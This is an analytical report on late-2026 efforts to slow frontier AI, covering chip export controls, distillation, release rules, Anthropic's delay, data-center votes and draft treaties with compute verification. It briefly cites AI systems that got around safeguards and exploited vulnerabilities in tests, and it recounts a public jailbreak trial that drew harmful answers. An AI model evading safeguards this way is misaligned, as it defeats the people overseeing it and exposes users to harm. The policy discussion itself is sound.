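| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (United States) | 175 |

For the three Chinese models, the lag halved between January 2025 and November 2026, with the controls in force throughout. Three models is a small sample, and the lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 93-day lag means a model can do tasks about 60% as long as frontier models can.

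Amazon can buy any American chip it can afford, yet its open-weight model was further behind than any of the Chinese ones. So access to chips can't be the only cause of the lag. The comparison is imperfect, since American companies mostly keep their best models closed.

Open models may even have been improving faster than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives doubling times of 3.9 months for the time horizons of open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. At those rates, open models would catch up in under a year. But METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the leading models, which are closed, is shorter than 5.5 months, so this is weak evidence that the gap was closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using a single set of tests to compare models over several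 years, because every test is tied to a particular period.

The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

Even if the controls caused all of that lag, they would have changed who has the best AI, not how quickly the best AI improves. They could have sped up the frontier slightly, because advanced chips are scarce and some of those that China couldn't buy probably went to American companies.

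### Distillation

Distillation is one reason a shortage of chips hasn't held Chinese models back further. In distillation, developers send difficult questions to a stronger model, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Working out the answers takes the most computation, and that happens on someone else's chips. Developers can then reuse the answers as often as they like.

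Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. After translation, they had 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

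People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their own answer. The more modest claim is probably safer, because distillation can't transfer everything a leading model can do and still takes computing power. But even if distillation is only one factor, it weakens the chip controls.

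A US crackdown on distillation alone in 2027 might have settled the question. Instead, the government and the AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which of these measures made the difference.

Distillation also ties China's progress to America's. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for this reason, an American slowdown wouldn't simply let China win, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. That seems right as long as China is behind, but Chinese companies could still use the slowdown to catch up.

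### US release rules

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

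These interventions delayed access to models that already existed. The frontier stayed where it was during the 19 days when Anthropic's customers couldn't use the two models. If the government held back every new model for 30 days, the best public model at any date would have a time horizon about 15% shorter than otherwise. The best unreleased model wouldn't necessarily be worse, and its developer could keep using it for research.

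A delayed release can slow development indirectly, because the company earns less and learns less from its users, and competitors have to wait before they can distill the model. Nineteen days is probably too short for these effects to matter much. The number of other releases the framework has delayed is unclear, because as of early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

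The White House Accord on Super Intelligence slows AI even less. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to a December Reuters story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Audits could make a future limit easier to enforce, but hiring an auditor doesn't require a company to train a weaker model or delay training.

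### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend.

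Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety and security. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

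In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that companies need to slow AI development, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

Suppose that every AI company in the world had stopped making progress for those six weeks. With a doubling time of 131 days, capability at any later date would be lower by a factor of

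2^(42/131) ≈ 1.25

A model that would have had a ten-hour time horizon would have an eight-hour one, and every later milestone would come 42 days late.

Anthropic's delay is far smaller than that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the true figure is probably a little higher.

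### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The factor of 1.25 is based on everything stopping, but Anthropic has postponed only one stage of training. Its researchers are still running smaller experiments and using their existing models. If the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it six weeks late would make the company lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. The 6% is made up, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the example shows how progress can be delayed much less than training.

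Developers also recover some of the lost time, because researchers keep finding better algorithms while the training run waits and can use them once it starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training. There is little historical evidence for overhangs, but the mechanism here is straightforward.

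Rojas reports that Amodei agrees small-scale research will recover some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. This seems to contradict the two-to-three-day estimate, which implies recovering about 94%, but the two claims may be about different delays. Anthropic's next model could arrive several weeks late, while the dangerous capabilities further ahead, which depend on years of research by many people and AI models, arrive only a few days late.

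Competitors are another reason to expect a small effect. The leading company sets the frontier, so if it pauses and the others don't, the frontier is delayed by at most the length of its lead. In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause could therefore use up much of a company's lead without changing the frontier much.

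It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise, because outsiders can't see its original schedule. One commenter on that post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Moving 100 people to other work is also disruptive, which makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely.

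### Waiting before using new models for research

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI. This could matter more than the previous measure. Amodei recommends that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The table shows the median delays forecast by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

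| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

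The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so the waits can add up. But research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. That is why even the 60-day rule falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay.

These are forecasts of a feedback loop that has barely begun, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. Both sets of figures rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other. The waiting-period forecasts assume that companies apply the wait consistently for years, which is a lot to expect of a voluntary experiment by one company.

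### Removing hacking material from training

A company can also change what its models are good at without slowing their overall progress. When the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it left out material about cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

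The model therefore fails about twice as often on that test as it would have without the filtering. But Moonshot's previous model scored only 33%, so the filtering canceled about a sixth of the improvement over that model. A model that is good at programming in general will be fairly good at hacking too, and leaving out some of the training material can't remove that overlap. Anyone can also download the weights and train the model further on the missing material.

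The filtering evidently didn't ruin the model for other purposes, since it was the leading open-weight model on Raschka's index in December. The filtering is like a catalytic converter in this respect, though much less effective.

### Votes against data centers

Some of the opposition to AI growth is about the local effects of data centers rather than how capable the models are. On November 3, 2026, American voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

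If enough places refuse data centers, AI companies will have less computing power or pay more for it. So far the effect is probably small. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, much as a factory can leave a country that limits its emissions. Data centers also take a long time to plan and build, so those that voters blocked in November would not be operating yet even if they had been approved. No one has published an estimate of how much computing power these votes have prevented or delayed.

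### Has any capability trend bent?

The measured trends show no downward bend. METR's November results still showed time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, and its study of Anthropic suggested that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published a graph of how well models predict text after pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the graph as showing "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so.

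Progress has even outpaced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development that many people considered extreme. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites a comparison between that scenario and METR's findings at Anthropic. In the scenario, AI doesn't speed up AI research by as much as METR found until about March 2027.

AI might have advanced even faster without these policies. The release rules date from June 2026, and the new chip rule and Anthropic's delay only from November, so their effects have had little time to appear in the data.

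Small delays may never be detected. The estimated range for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six, so nobody could detect a 1.25-fold difference by testing one model. Tests of several leading models would probably reveal a larger slowdown. For example, if the doubling time had increased from 131 to 262 days for a year, time horizons would end that year about 2.6 times shorter than without the change. These tests have so far shown growth at least as fast as before.

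## Which of the helpful features does AI have?

AI has several of the features that helped earlier limits succeed. A few companies develop the most capable models, and they depend on chips that even fewer companies can make. But AI is worth far more than most things that countries have agreed to limit, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and there is no substitute for it.

The helpful features are also likely to weaken. Every year developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a limit on chips gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

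| Feature | AI in December 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, at the frontier | CFC makers, carmakers |
| Chokepoint | Yes, advanced chips | Nuclear material |
| Substitute | Partial (existing models, narrow systems) | Simulated nuclear tests |
| Verification | Possible for large training runs, poor for research | Between nuclear tests and biological weapons |
| Penalty for staying out | None yet, but chip exports could serve | Trade restrictions on CFCs |
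| Visible harm | Small incidents so far | Genetic engineering in 1974 |
| Value given up | High | Fossil fuels, battleships |

### Few developers and fewer chip suppliers

Frontier models are expensive, which keeps the number of developers small. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies. Belfield expected that by 2030 a training run might use 10,000 times as many calculations as GPT-4's did. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips and about as much electricity as the largest nuclear power plants produce, more than any university or start-up could pay for.

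Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Nuclear technology is less concentrated. Belfield reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the list of sensitive goods that the main nuclear exporters jointly control.

These advantages apply mainly to the frontier. Chinese developers are only months behind despite having far less computing power, and more companies can reach any given level of capability each year. A limit on the best models would therefore restrict a handful of companies, while a limit set at the level of two years ago would restrict many more. Belfield also accepts that the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved a lot, or if developers could spread training across many sites instead of a few huge ones.

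### Copies and better algorithms

A trained model is a set of files. Once a company publishes them, nobody can take them back, as the US government found with encryption software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits therefore have to apply before training. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to control everyone who could run it.

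Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A job that takes 16 chips today would take five or six next year, and one in about two and a half years. Some improvements come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself, which equals nearly two years of average progress.

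A fixed limit on training compute would therefore go out of date by allowing more capability every year. The American limit on encryption keys also went out of date, but in the opposite direction.

### What countries and companies would give up

Countries accept limits more easily when a technology is valuable mainly because rivals have it, which is partly true of AI. Its military value resembles a battleship's, so if the United States and China accepted the same limit, neither would fall behind the other. Its commercial value is more like that of coal, because a hospital that uses AI to read scans benefits whatever hospitals abroad are doing.

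The split among companies fits this distinction. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. A developer that fears being overtaken might welcome a limit that also covers its rivals. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all AI developers, so a general limit would reduce its sales.

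*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Such statements are easy to make while no agreement is on offer, but they do suggest that some of the pressure to go fast comes from competition, which a common limit could reduce.

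In Verfassungsblog, Maas wrote that control by a single institution and public aversion had also helped countries give up a technology. He thought both were absent or weak for AI. No single institution controls AI today either, but public aversion has probably grown since Maas wrote in 2022. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most other countries, including the ones that would have to be persuaded next.

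### Could narrower or safer systems be the substitute?

CFC makers could sell their replacement chemicals to the same customers. The equivalent for AI would be a system that brings most of the benefits of a more capable general model without the added danger.

One possibility is narrow systems, which do a single kind of job, such as driving a car. Scher and colleagues' proposal explicitly allows them. They would preserve some of AI's most valuable uses, especially in science and medicine. But many customers want one model that can write, program and answer questions about anything, and a collection of narrow systems would probably be a poor replacement.

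This year's general models may be a better substitute for next year's. Under the same proposal, people could keep using existing models, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. The United States made a similar switch when it stopped testing nuclear weapons and focused on maintaining the ones it had. Relying on existing models would suit users better than developers, who would lose the chance to overtake each other.

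Safer general models would come closest to what the chemical companies did, but they aren't ready. Finke describes a 2025 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which developers tried to make a model refuse harmful requests. When they opened the test to the public, several people got harmful answers in all ten test cases within five days.

The replacements for CFCs weren't ready in 1987 either, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish them. But chemists could already name 14 molecules worth trying, while AI researchers have several approaches and don't agree on which would be enough. Finke discusses methods that fully explain a model's answers and mathematical proofs that a model is safe, though many developers consider such proofs out of reach. Finke doesn't regard any of the approaches as sufficient alone.

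### Disputed harm

The worst harms that people fear from AI haven't happened. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything. That is a large share, but most respondents put the chance lower.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them point out that the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and that no comparable event has created agreement about AI.

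Smaller incidents have begun to influence governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that got around the safeguards in tests and exploited vulnerabilities. Governments limited battleships even though the ships had done no visible harm to the public, so disagreement about the danger makes an AI limit harder but not impossible.

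### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The proposal's main limit is on the total number of calculations developers may use to train a model.

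| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

This limit is strict enough to rule out training runs that companies have already done. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the limit. Companies could keep using such models but could not train new ones with that much computation. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous model, and the coalition could change them later.

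To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in total in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the rule exempts small users while limiting how much computing they can do.

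The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would otherwise make its limit on computing power ineffective. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea." They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

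This is the least tested part of the plan. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, but AI research has many more ordinary uses. The 1974 pause in genetic engineering is probably a closer match, and it lasted only months.

The draft would start with measures to build trust and add the limits in stages. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist.

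### A pause button and a chip agreement

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose what they call a "Compute Pause Button," a set of controls that would let governments halt the training of models above a threshold. They combine three kinds of control:

- Chips would have built-in limits on how much computation they can do, or would need a license that their owner has to renew.
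- A global registry would record who made, sold and bought each chip, and sellers would check the identity of their customers.
- Governments would restrict chip exports and set production quotas.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. If a new model matched the best earlier ones on a broad set of tests with half the computing power, the panel could lower the threshold. That would deal with gradual progress in algorithms, but the panel could only react after someone had trained the more efficient model.

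They cite the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate their export controls. These are useful precedents for inspecting factories and tracking goods, but none held back the most advanced version of a technology while its leading producers still wanted to improve it. The nuclear treaty mostly restricts access, and the countries that already had weapons kept them. The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent for a limit on size.

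Belfield's proposal addresses the missing penalty for staying out. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement," a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. This works like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It would put strong pressure on most countries, which can't make such chips, and less on China, which makes its own, though far fewer of them. The United States would face little pressure, since the agreement depends on American cooperation.

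### What inspectors would check

Al Ramiah and colleagues take most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which considers how the United States and China could check on each other. It examines three questions that inspectors would need to answer.

| Question | Methods that rely on access | Methods that need new technology |
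|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips report their own location |
| Is anyone using them for a large training run? | Inspectors compare records of the work with the chips' capacity | A secure processor checks each chip's memory against the declared work |
| Is this the right model to test? | The developer gives evaluators access to the model | Secure hardware confirms that the tested model is the one in use |

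A server could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the chip replies within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places could narrow this down without revealing the exact address.

Inspectors could check for large training runs by accounting for a data center's chip time. A data center with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Its owner would declare what the chips did, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both countries trust. If the declared work checks out and few chip-hours are unaccounted for, the center can't have carried out a large training run. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both countries trust "a tall order," since each would worry about leaking its secrets to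 the other.

Limits on connections between chips might be easier. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Inspectors could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. People could still use the models, but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

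Most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Where the technology isn't ready, physical inspections can often replace it.

Verifying a limit on training therefore looks feasible if governments let foreign inspectors into their data centers. That is a big condition, because disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. Large data centers are visible from a distance, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside signs such as power use could reliably show what the chips are doing.

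### When a limit would end

A country may refuse to join an agreement if it can't see how it would get out. Finke compared eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none would end once countries reached a stated goal. Most let a country withdraw by giving notice, often after "extraordinary events." The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty that limited defenses against nuclear missiles.

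Several possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit have obvious weaknesses. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. A long period without accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the limit would have kept the more dangerous models from existing. Progress in safety research is the right thing to measure, but countries would argue about how much is enough.

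Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. This partly follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone problem before the Montreal Protocol set any limits. Finke would set the limits before the study because AI develops so much faster.

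A member could also leave with four months' notice if, for example, a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken that long, so members would have time to respond. Such short notice also makes the agreement fragile, whereas the Washington treaty required two years. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

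### Does nuclear history apply to AI?

Critics say that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead AI. Uranium is physical and radioactive, which makes it easier to detect than software or even chips. AI also has thousands of ordinary uses. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI," modeled on the UN agency that inspects nuclear facilities, stress the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own difficulties with enforcement.

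Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for example by showing what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China could easily see a freeze on frontier AI in the same way.

The reply is fair, and the rest of nuclear history is more encouraging here than the Baruch Plan. China accepted the test ban in 1996 despite being far behind the United States in testing, but by then it had the weapons it considered essential. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States and China have no such shared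 view of AI.

Speed is probably the most important difference. Nuclear negotiators could take years over a treaty without the technology changing much. Hatz notes that AI may change so quickly that a comparison is no longer relevant by the time researchers finish studying it.

### Lost benefits and new powers

A limit on AI would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list several, including useful AI that would never be built, losses for industry and investors, and the end of the American lead. Maas adds that people may need advanced AI to deal with other catastrophic risks.

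They answer that a delay only postpones these benefits, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify large sacrifices. If that estimate is right, the conclusion is hard to dispute. But someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer not to wait an extra ten years for the medicines that better AI might bring. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk, which is why the lack of agreement on harm is such an obstacle.

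Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of ten people or fewer. That may be true, but an agreement would still need protections against abuse. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers for the authorities, control shared by several countries, and transparent rules.

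### Rivals and overhang

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A two-country agreement would therefore provide a useful amount of time, but the proposed pause of decades would require nearly every country to take part.

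The coalition would first restrict chip exports to holdouts, then impose sanctions, and finally try to disrupt dangerous projects. Small countries would probably give in at the first or second step. Disruption could mean sabotage or military force, which would be extremely risky against a country with nuclear weapons.

Overhang is a separate problem, because chips and algorithms could keep improving while the limit was in force. Suppose a limit freezes spending on training for five years, and everything else improves at the rates Epoch AI estimated, 1.4 times a year for chips and 2.8 times for algorithms. When the limit ends, the same money buys

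1.4⁵ × 2.8⁵ ≈ 930

times as much effective compute. At the recent pace, developers would have needed about three years to achieve that growth. So three of the five years could come back soon after the limit ended.

If the agreement also stopped progress in algorithms, only chips would have improved, by a factor of about 5.4, which is worth roughly nine months. The unpopular restriction on research therefore makes a large difference here too.

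Even nine months may be an overestimate, because a limit would reduce demand for advanced chips and so probably slow their improvement. Finke also envisions raising the limit in steps instead of removing it all at once, which would spread out any catch-up and let members stop if something went wrong.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments have discussed AI limits much more seriously since September 2026. That month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, and said "we need more than good intentions" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort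 to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The Paris Call of November 9 brought together nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate," and the signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents.

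An agreed format for test results and incident reports would help with verification later. But the declaration sets no limit on capability or computing power, and each company decides when to use its own shutdown mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Google and Meta didn't sign, and neither did the United States or China, the two countries that any limit on frontier AI would need.

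The United States and China have been holding their own talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at a summit in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety. Cold War rivals set up similar channels, and such channels can prevent misunderstandings even when the two sides agree on little else.

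President Trump and President Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They seemed to mean different things by this. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI must remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The United States had also tightened its chip export controls just before the meeting.

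The clearest result concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers how armies use AI, and both countries could follow it while developing more capable models as fast as they can.

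On November 23 Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin with common safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such a framework would be closer to the Vienna Convention than to the Montreal Protocol, which followed it two years later.

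AI can change a lot in two years. If the length of software tasks that models can finish doubles every 131 days, it would be about seven times as long by Guterres's deadline and almost 50 times as long a year later. Governments can move faster when the leading powers want an agreement, as they did at the Washington naval conference, which took about three months.
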